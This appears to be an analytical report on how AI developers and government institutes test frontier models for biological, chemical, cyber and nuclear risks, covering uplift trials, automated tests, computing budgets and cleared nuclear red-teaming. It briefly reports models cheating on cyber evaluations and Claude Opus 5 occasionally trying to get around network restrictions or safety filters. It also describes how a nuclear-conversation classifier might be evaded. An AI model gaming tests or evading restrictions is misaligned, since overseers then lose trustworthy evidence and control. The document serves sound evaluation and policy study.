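A smaller trial costs less. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, ran one with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave five of them the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five only the internet. Over three days, participants had to put a gene for proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, into harmless bacteria and get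 the bacteria to produce proinsulin.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without. With groups this small, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a great deal of uplift or with none. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups' results.

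Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should focus on recording in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong, rather than on reaching statistical significance. Their own observations partly support this. In an earlier version of the exercise, volunteers used a model that could process images and speak, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A ten-person study is large enough to find a problem like that. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has to know roughly how much the model helps, and the number of participants matters for estimating that.

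The Los Alamos researchers judged their pilot task too easy because most of the control group could finish it, which left little room for a model to improve on that group's performance. In Active Site's trial, so few people in either group finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Trying tasks out on more novices beforehand would fix both problems, but it takes time and staff before the real trial begins.

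### Whether money or staff is the tighter limit

METR's author considers skilled staff a tighter limit than cost, and mainly means people who are excellent at operations. Here, operations means recruiting and scheduling participants, keeping a laboratory stocked and making sure nobody learns which group a sample came from. The author has an interest in the matter, since the same post advertises jobs at Active Site, but the claim can be compared with other evidence.

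Active Site had little trouble finding novices for its trial. It recruited 153 of the 160 it wanted, and on average they came to 37 of the 39 sessions. People who know how to run these trials are much rarer. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for their study of uplift-trial methods and interviewed 16, ten of whom had worked on only one uplift study. In the later rounds of recruitment, interviewees kept suggesting names already on the list, and one said that the "AI uplift world" was "still kind of small".

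The field may also be small because few funders had ever paid for such trials. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when Active Site's trial was still running and nobody had yet publicly completed a large wet-lab trial. So the shortage of experienced people is real, but the interviews don't show whether more money would have produced more of them. Staff also account for part of the $1.9 million, since four salaries for a year would come to several hundred thousand dollars.

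The largest developers can easily afford $1.9 million, so cost is hardly the reason if they don't run such trials. For a government institute, the same sum is a serious commitment. It equals about an eighth of CAISI's estimated yearly funding, which has to cover many other tests. Three outside organisations funded this trial: the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI developers), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

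The co-author's claim therefore seems right for a repeat of the same trial by a rich developer or a group of them. The trial already has a design and willing novices, and lacks only a team that can run it quickly. The claim is less convincing for trials big enough to detect moderate uplift, or for trials whose participants are expensive.

### Trials in chemistry and trials with experts

Hong and colleagues found that earlier wet-lab studies were rare, and were either very short or limited to ten people at most. The trials published so far have tested novices on biology tasks. In its summary, Active Site says it could extend the method to chemical synthesis and to participants with more training, such as PhD students. The lack of a chemistry trial is a large gap in coverage, and it is easy to miss because developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together under one label.

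Safety may be a bigger obstacle to chemistry trials than cost, though they would also need an ethics board, a laboratory and a few dozen novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that a task is acceptable only if no likely mistake can create a hazard, which excludes any task whose harmless ingredients become dangerous when mixed wrongly. Biology offers stand-ins that meet this standard, including a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Chemistry tasks involve mixing substances, and novices working out a procedure for themselves will sometimes mix the wrong ones. Researchers could choose very mild reactions, but these might have little in common with the synthesis of a nerve agent.

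Trials with experts are hard for other reasons. METR's author wants to know whether AI helps teams of experts design new kinds of weapon, which could do far more damage than anything a novice could make from a known recipe. Experts can already do most standard tasks without a model's help, so the trial needs a new task, which has no known correct answer to grade against. Active Site could compare the DNA a participant produced with a reference sequence letter by letter, but graders of a new design have to judge whether it would work, and they may disagree.

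Testing experts in teams also takes more people, because the members of a team succeed or fail together and so count as one unit in the statistics. Two groups of 75, the size Active Site planned for, would then mean 150 teams. With four people in each, that is 600 experts, all of whom would have to leave their jobs for weeks. If a team succeeded, the researchers would have a dangerous new idea to contain, so such studies need stricter oversight from the start.

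Developers have so far tested experts on written work instead of in the laboratory. Anthropic's trials, in which biologists write protocols, avoid most of the expense of wet-lab work. They show whether a model improves an expert's plan, but not whether the plan would work in a laboratory. The gap between planning an experiment and carrying it out is smaller for experts than for novices, so written trials are probably a better substitute for wet-lab trials when the participants are experts.

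### Pooled trials twice a year

The proposal for large trials twice a year depends on sharing them. METR's author suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government institutes run the trials, with several models tested in each. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. Staff from six AI companies helped design and run Active Site's trial. If those companies split the annual bill equally, each would pay about $630,000.

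Romero-Severson and colleagues also think that nobody can run a wet-lab trial for every model release. They suggest that a consortium run one or more large trials, find exactly where uplift occurs, and turn those points into tests that a computer can repeat on later models. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that shared sets of tasks would bring "huge economies of scale", because each team now designs its own from scratch.

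Adding a model to a trial is cheap only if the same participants use it. Participants in Active Site's trial could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result describes access to all three companies' models together. A pooled trial like this is a good way to find out whether the best models available give novices dangerous help, but it doesn't show how much each company's model helped, so it is a poor guide to which developer needs to act. Measuring each model's effect would require a separate group of about 75 people per model, which would eliminate much of the saving.

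Delay is another weakness. Active Site's sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6. A team that reuses the same tasks and analysis should be faster, but unless it is much faster, each trial's results will be about models that already have successors.

This is tolerable if a developer can correct its mistake. When a company runs a model on its own computers and a trial shows unexpected uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards within days, but only if it has already built them. Filters for dangerous weapons questions probably took months to develop. When a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may already have a copy, and tighter safeguards come too late. A trial of such a model is most useful before release, when there is least time to run one. METR's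 post acknowledges this limit and says that the plan also fails if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. It suggests a continuous trial when evidence must always be current, with new participants joining as new models come out.

Trials of the same size would also miss moderate changes. The co-author's example of a result that would matter for policy is an uplift of 15 percentage points. A trial with 76 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that uplift if 7% of the control group and 22% of the model group finished the core tasks. But after seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, trials of this size will find no significant difference for years, even if models are slowly becoming more helpful. The forecasters gave those answers before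 SecureBio and RAND showed how many of the 2025 failures came from mistakes that newer models no longer make.

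## What automated tests cover when time and computing are limited

Anthropic released three models in less than two months of 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The company's rules allow it to skip uplift trials and other costly tests for models that do not advance the frontier, which matters a great deal at that pace.

So far the company has applied this rule consistently. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both advanced the frontier and got expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 got only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, and the expert panels returned for Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI takes a similar shortcut in what it publishes. It left results outside biology out of the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model built on GPT-5.5, because it judged the two models comparable in those areas.

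### The tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic ran five automated evaluations for chemical and biological risks on Opus 5, all about biology. Three concerned known weapons: a pair of long virology tasks, in which the model works through the steps of obtaining and designing a virus; the Virology Capabilities Test; and a test of whether DNA designs get past synthesis companies' checks.

The other two tests cover skills that could help someone develop a new weapon. Anthropic ran them with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences and their scores without being told what the scores measure. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. In the other, it predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus will still assemble their outer shell.

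| Test | Result Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.22, the experts' average | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DNA screening | Designs for all 10 pathogens pass at least one check | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Passed | Passed |
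| Virus shells | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed | Passed |

Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons and relied on monitoring and on filters that block the most dangerous chemical requests. The system card reports scores on organic chemistry tasks such as planning a multi-step synthesis, but it presents them as a measure of scientific usefulness. Opus 5 scored 61.6% and Mythos 5 58.9%.

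Anthropic left out the human tests for Opus 5, which left five evaluations in biology and none for chemical weapons. Chemists had tested the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that its chemical red-teamers rated that model's help at or near specialist level, higher than the median rating in biology. In a separate uplift trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet.

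### Whether Opus 5 was the weaker model

Anthropic left out the human tests because it ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5, but the automated scores do not support that ranking. Opus 5 did better on the Virology Capabilities Test, the DNA test and one of the two virology tasks, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting virus shells. Mythos 5 did better on the other virology task and slightly better on most measures in a longer version of the RNA test. In that version, each model studied eight graded attempts by an earlier model and had 24 hours of tool use instead of two.

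The same rule was easier to defend for Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that it scored only 0.45 on the Virology Capabilities Test and trailed Mythos 5 on both of Dyno's tests, but did better on the DNA test, with 5 pathogens out of 10.

The company relied partly on a small protein-design experiment to test Opus 5. Each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a campaign to produce 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice. In one run, it stopped trying to distinguish between the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. It got stuck checking its own work in both runs.

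Three runs are very few. If both models succeeded half the time, one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5 would still occur one time in eight. The failures also look more like bad working habits than missing knowledge, so a user who noticed the problem might be able to correct the model. But people who make wide use of the models seem to agree with Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in biology and hacking, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training.

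The ranking matters because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the older model, was below but near its threshold for novel weapons. That threshold is the point at which a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. A slightly stronger model might cross it, so even a small mistake about which model is stronger could matter.

The judgement also affected safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biological research. Opus 5 got the same level of protection as the older Opus 4.8. If human tests had shown that Opus 5 was as capable as Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had a reason to add the stricter filters, so those tests might have changed the safeguards on Opus 5.

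Part of the difficulty is that recent models score too high for the automated tests to rule out serious help. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later models, says Anthropic's assessments of novel weapons have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" for this reason.

### Cyber tests and the computing budget

The automated cyber tests did distinguish between the two models. The table shows four of the five that Anthropic ran on Opus 5. An exploit is a way to turn a software flaw into a working attack.

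| Test | What the result counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 132 | 99 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits for flaws the model found itself | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploits in 250 attempts | 221 | 131 |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks completed | 47.0% | 33.7% |

Anthropic had also retired an older test, CyberGym, because the best models had nearly reached its maximum score, and added two harder ones. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, poorly secured ones. Mythos 5's advantage therefore seems to be mainly in writing exploits.

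Automated tests need computing but no laboratory. Testers usually measure computing in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token budget limits all the text a model takes in and produces in one attempt, including its reasoning. If the budget is too small, a model capable of the task runs out of tokens before finishing it.

AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can affect test results. On the institute's short hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the budget, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. The institute also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

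The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set in May took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The direction of the effect is much better established than its exact size.

Progress also looks faster with a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months on the smaller budget, for example, it would double about every three months on the larger one. A government that relied on the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do now and how soon they will be able to do more.

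When a test has a small token budget, the hardest tasks are the first it fails to measure, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. One of its practice networks, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

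More computing does not help in every case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared results at the usual published computing budgets with results at much larger ones.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
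| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra computing raised scores on the two programming and computer tests only a little, partly because testers already ran them with large computing budgets. HealthBench scores also hardly rose, even though that test's usual budget is tiny. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

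The experiment's design may increase the gains. In the hacking tests, models learned whether they had succeeded and could keep trying. This is fair for hacking, since a real attacker also finds out whether a break-in worked. The gains can be smaller on tasks where models would not normally get such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not.

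None of these tests covers dangerous biology. Anthropic gave Opus 5 one million tokens for the standard RNA task and two million for the longer version, while UK AISI allowed 100 million on its practice networks. More tokens might not help, because a model can't test on a computer whether a virus it has designed would work. But results obtained with these budgets may not show the model's full ability.

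Research on defence supports the same conclusion. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found in *Beyond Success Rate* that the performance of AI agents that investigate network attacks depends more on disciplined use of tools than on how much reasoning they can do. Testers therefore need to find out how much extra computing helps in each domain, and to publish the computing budget with the score. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score reported without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

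### What long cyber tests cost

A single attempt at a hacking task is cheap. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an average cost of around $10 and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. In its own tests, which allowed up to 1,000 rounds of action, Irregular paid under $1 for easy tasks and close to $100 for a few hard ones.

Runs on practice networks cost more because they use more of their token budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. None of these models finished The Last Ones, but Mythos Preview did. Its price per token is five times that of Opus, according to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is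 Proof of Work*, so a full-length run would cost a few hundred dollars.

The total cost depends on how many tasks and repeats a tester needs. The table uses those prices to estimate the cost of testing one model. The last row is hypothetical and assumes that each attempt at a week-long task uses one billion tokens at Opus's rate.

| Test | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
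| 71 short hacking tasks, five attempts each | 355 | $10 | $3,600 |
| Three practice networks, ten attempts each | 30 | $85 | $2,600 |
| The same networks, with a model five times as expensive | 30 | $425 | $12,800 |
| 70 week-long tasks, five attempts each | 350 | $850 | $300,000 |

Thirty attempts by an expensive model would cost about as much as one participant in Active Site's laboratory trial. Computing costs should therefore not stop a government institute from running long cyber tests now, although testing many models at several budgets would cost much more. The last row suggests that this could change as models become able to do longer work. Success rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. Falling prices per token will offset some of that increase.

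To avoid paying for useless computing, UK AISI and Irregular suggest dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and checking how the result changes with the budget for each attempt. The cost per success starts high because short attempts rarely succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as failing attempts run longer. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible limit for tests that estimate what an attack would cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that the cost per success is especially informative about attackers with little money who try many targets and need only some attempts to work. A well-funded attacker may spend beyond that limit, so a test of the worst case needs a larger budget.

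UK AISI also hopes to use cheaper runs to forecast the results of expensive ones. Until it can do so reliably, it keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for tracking progress over time, even though it knows the cap understates ability. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often on the existing tasks that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. It needs longer tasks as well as more computing, and people have to write those tasks and time experts doing them. So far it has timed experts on only a little over a third of the existing tasks.

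### Building and containing practice networks

These prices cover only the model's computing. Building the practice networks also takes specialist work. A practice network, or cyber range, contains simulated computers, services and deliberate weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence. UK AISI credits an outside security firm, SpecterOps (2026), with designing and building the ranges it uses in its research.

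*RangeFactory* (2026) describes an automated method that produced 1,148 working practice networks from 287 attack sequences, each in four sizes from about 7 to 50 visible machines. AI agents took 51% to 74% more actions and 71% to 84% more time on larger networks. To keep the cost manageable, the researchers gave each model one attempt of up to an hour per network and setting. Relying on a single attempt is a weakness because agents' results vary a lot between attempts, as *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found with another reusable set of networks. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more networks and making more attempts at each.

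Realism is harder to automate. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so nobody responds when a model sets off an alarm. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include defenders who fight back. UK AISI has started to add security measures, and its newer range, Doing Life, has anti-virus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, and no model the institute had tested by July had finished the range.

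Testers also have to keep the model contained. They are telling a capable hacking agent to attack, often without its usual safeguards, so a flaw in the practice network's isolation could put real systems at risk. Even in ordinary use inside Anthropic, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters, though in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. In July 2026 AISI published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for faulty settings in the institute's own research platform. This kind of work takes staff time that is not included in the price of a run.

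### When an automated test can replace a human one

An automated test is a good substitute when the model does the whole harmful task itself and a program can tell whether it succeeded. Hacking comes close to meeting both conditions. An agent that takes over a realistic network has done most of what an attacker would want, and no person has to carry out its advice. The main doubts are whether real networks are harder to take over and whether the agent had enough computing power during the test.

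People still have to check the grading of automated tests. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success that a program records may not be real. ExploitGym, one of the tests Anthropic added for Opus 5, includes a second check of whether the agent exploited the intended flaw, but the judge is the same model that is taking the test.

In biology, a high score on an automated test is weaker evidence, as Active Site's trial showed. A low score can still justify skipping a human trial if the test gave the model a fair chance to show its ability, but Opus 5's scores were too high to justify skipping one.

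Tests with people can also find abilities that the automated ones miss. None of the five automated tests measures what people and a model can achieve together. For Mythos 5, the strongest sign of ability relevant to novel weapons came from the harmless crop-protection exercise, in which two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists.

Evidence from people is cheap to gather when a developer's own staff do the relevant work. Anthropic no longer relies on its automated tests of AI research, because Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them. It now relies mainly on its researchers' daily experience of using the model, which it would have anyway, but it has no equivalent source of evidence about chemical weapons.

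Opus 5's limited testing favoured domains that a computer can grade. Cyber had five automated tests and UK AISI's networks, biology had five tests, and chemical weapons had none. The attention to cyber may reflect the risk, since models had recently become much better at hacking. The lack of chemical tests is harder to explain by risk, because experts had rated Mythos 5's help more highly in chemistry than in biology. Anthropic may consider a chemical attack less severe than a biological one, but it uses the same thresholds for both kinds of weapon.

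Difficulty of grading does not fully explain this either. Anthropic scored about 1,250 attempts at its organic chemistry problems, so it can test at least some chemical skills on a large scale. But for Opus 5 it lacked a set of chemical weapons questions comparable to the virology tasks, which SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop. If such a set cost about $0.4 million, as the Virology Capabilities Test did, Anthropic could run it on every model that does not get an expert panel, at least until models scored too high for it to be useful.

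## Nuclear and radiological testing behind security clearances

A developer could probably buy a good set of chemical weapons questions for a few hundred thousand dollars, but no private company can buy a complete set on nuclear weapons, because some of the questions and many of the answers would be classified.

### Why a private tester cannot write or grade the whole test

Restricted Data is secret no matter who produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* how the doctrine could apply to AI models. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can be fined or imprisoned. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so.

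Using only public sources does not remove the risk. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and wrote an article about it for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government later dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on its argument.

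A test set could contain Restricted Data even if the person writing it never saw a secret document, because collecting public facts and arranging them into the steps of building a weapon might create such data. A model's answer could create it in the same way, and the developer would then have Restricted Data in its files.

The developer can't determine on its own whether this has happened. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the Atomic Energy Act gives the department authority over Restricted Data throughout the government. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, therefore depends on the Energy Department's judgement just as a private company does.

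The doctrine may be milder in practice than its name suggests. *Privately generated restricted data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, preserves an older version of the department's rules, which let the department classify privately generated information only if the energy secretary or deputy secretary personally decided to do so in writing. But a tester can't know in advance what they would decide, so a cautious company will avoid realistic questions about weapon design, which would show most clearly whether a model is dangerous.

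### People, premises and waiting times

A realistic test needs people with security clearances to write the questions and grade the answers. The Department of Energy has its own two levels of clearance, Q and L. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) describes Q as roughly equivalent to Top Secret and L as equivalent to Secret.

The test also needs approved premises. Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 1016* lists federal rules for private holders of Restricted Data. The rules cover security approval for the building, government inspections, the copying, sending and destruction of documents, and any computer that stores or processes the information.

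A chatbot normally runs on the developer's servers, and the developer may keep records of each conversation. A tester who typed in a nuclear secret would be sending it to a system not approved for classified information. The developer therefore has to put a copy of the model, one of its most valuable assets, on an approved system and trust whoever runs that system to protect it.

Small organisations may not have to build such a system themselves. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the US government on industrial security, a speaker described an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's computers. This would reduce the cost of premises, but the people doing the work would still need clearances.

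The table gives official average waiting times for a first clearance.

| Applicants | Period | Secret or L | Top Secret or Q | Cases counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Energy | Fiscal year 2024 | 82–98 days | 144–174 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole government | Late 2025 | 92 days | 205 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defence contractors | 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |

The Energy Department's figures, which ClearanceJobs reported, are the most relevant to nuclear testing but the oldest. The government-wide figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, an official progress report on vetting government workers. The contractors' figures, also from ClearanceJobs, include the slowest cases, which the other two rows leave out.

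That difference in counting can't explain the whole gap, so contractors probably wait longer in general. If their Secret cases were otherwise like the government's, the slowest 10% would have to average more than three years to raise the overall average from 92 days to 197. More than half of contractors' wait for a Top Secret clearance, 126 of the 243 days, comes after the background investigation, while officials decide whether to approve the applicant.

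All these numbers are approximate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found errors in the official data on waiting times, citing the Energy Department as an example. It also found that the official definition leaves out some of the time at the start of the process.

According to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, the average investigation time for the highest-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearance, has fallen from 157 days to 60. The council also estimates that about 80% of the workers it covers can start their jobs before the final decision, though starting work does not necessarily give them access to nuclear secrets.

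These delays are long compared with the time between model releases. At the contractors' average, a specialist who applied for a Top Secret clearance when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 would receive it around February 2027. But once cleared, a specialist can test one model after another, so the wait can explain why a tester starts late but not why a domain goes untested for years. The NNSA and the national laboratories also employ many people who already have the right clearances.

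### What OpenAI tested without secrets

Testers without security clearances can still ask a model about nuclear engineering, the unclassified steps towards a nuclear weapon, and radiological devices. OpenAI tested o3-mini on all three in January 2025.

The ten experts who tested OpenAI's model came through Scale, a company that supplies data and testers to AI developers. They were trained in OpenAI's risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them before questioning a version of the model that does not refuse requests. OpenAI had other reviewers recheck the eight of 123 conversations that the experts rated high risk. It mentions no similar review of the 61 rated low risk, so the checks it describes could only make the model look safer.

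The experts also had no classified information to check answers against, so their ratings are most reliable for steps that public sources describe well.

OpenAI's first question set had 222 multiple-choice items on nuclear engineering, including enrichment, theft of nuclear material and weapons physics. The second had 87 harder items, which required calculations, links between fields, or knowledge that people usually get from experience. o3-mini did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o1 model on the first set and about 10% worse on the second. These comparisons help evaluators see whether models are improving, but not how much knowledge would make one dangerous.

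OpenAI concluded that, as far as it could test, the version it launched could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. This conclusion depends partly on safeguards, because the launched version refuses many dangerous requests. It mostly refused when OpenAI gave it the prompts that had led to the eight high ratings. A user who got around the refusals would have a model much closer to the one that experts rated medium risk in 54 conversations.

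OpenAI wrote at the time that a comprehensive evaluation would require help from the Department of Energy. Three months later it moved nuclear and radiological risks to its list for further research. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* still includes them in the CBRN category, but OpenAI has not stated what result on a nuclear evaluation would put a model in a higher risk tier. The middle tier refers only to known biological or chemical threats, and the top tier's only example of a new weapon is biological. OpenAI promises to keep studying how nuclear and radiological attacks might happen, and to consult national security officials on how to test for them.

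### Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA

Anthropic was already working with the Department of Energy's nuclear specialists when OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the department's involvement. In April 2024, specialists from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. The partnership provided the necessary computers, and the NNSA already had people with clearances.

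The next problem was how to use the results. The NNSA could not give Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, they solved this in four steps:

- After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
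- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.
- Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
- The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that it mistook the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations for harmless ones.

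These percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would be harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. With no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, where harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 nuclear conversations, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic saw false alarms after launch, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless.

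The test may also overstate how well the classifier would catch a real weapons programme. The classifier and the test prompts both came from the NNSA's guidance, so a high score mainly shows that Anthropic followed that guidance. A skilled user might disguise each request as ordinary engineering. In real use, however, the classifier flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

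Anthropic has not published what the NNSA found about Claude itself, so outsiders can't tell whether any version of Claude could help with a secret step in weapon design, or whether later versions became more capable of it. Neither Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* nor the weapons tests it reported for Claude Opus 5 provide this information. Anthropic seems to rely on the NNSA for this domain.

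Relying on one agency made the testing vulnerable to politics. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued. The dispute could end the most thorough nuclear testing that any developer has described, even though it was unrelated to how well Claude could help someone build a bomb.

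### Whether other developers have the same access

Anthropic is the only developer whose models the NNSA is publicly known to have tested in this way. It offered to share its method through the industry's Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar filters with the agency. This could lead more companies to install filters without testing how much nuclear information their models can provide.

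Several other developers now have access to classified systems. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments before launch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI could use these environments to test for nuclear risks, hacking risks or both. It would need the Energy Department's help to ask realistic questions about nuclear weapon design.

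OpenAI's position has changed more. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that it is among the companies that have signed agreements allowing the Pentagon to use their models on classified systems. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models also run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos staff use them for national security research, which is different from testing them for dangerous abilities. Still, OpenAI now has models at a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, so a lack of approved computers is a weaker reason not to test than it was in January 2025.

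OpenAI's next few model releases offer a way to check how much secrecy matters. Without revealing any findings, OpenAI could announce that cleared staff had tested a model, as Anthropic did. If it makes no such announcement, a more likely explanation than secrecy is that it considers the risk low or that the government does not have staff to spare.

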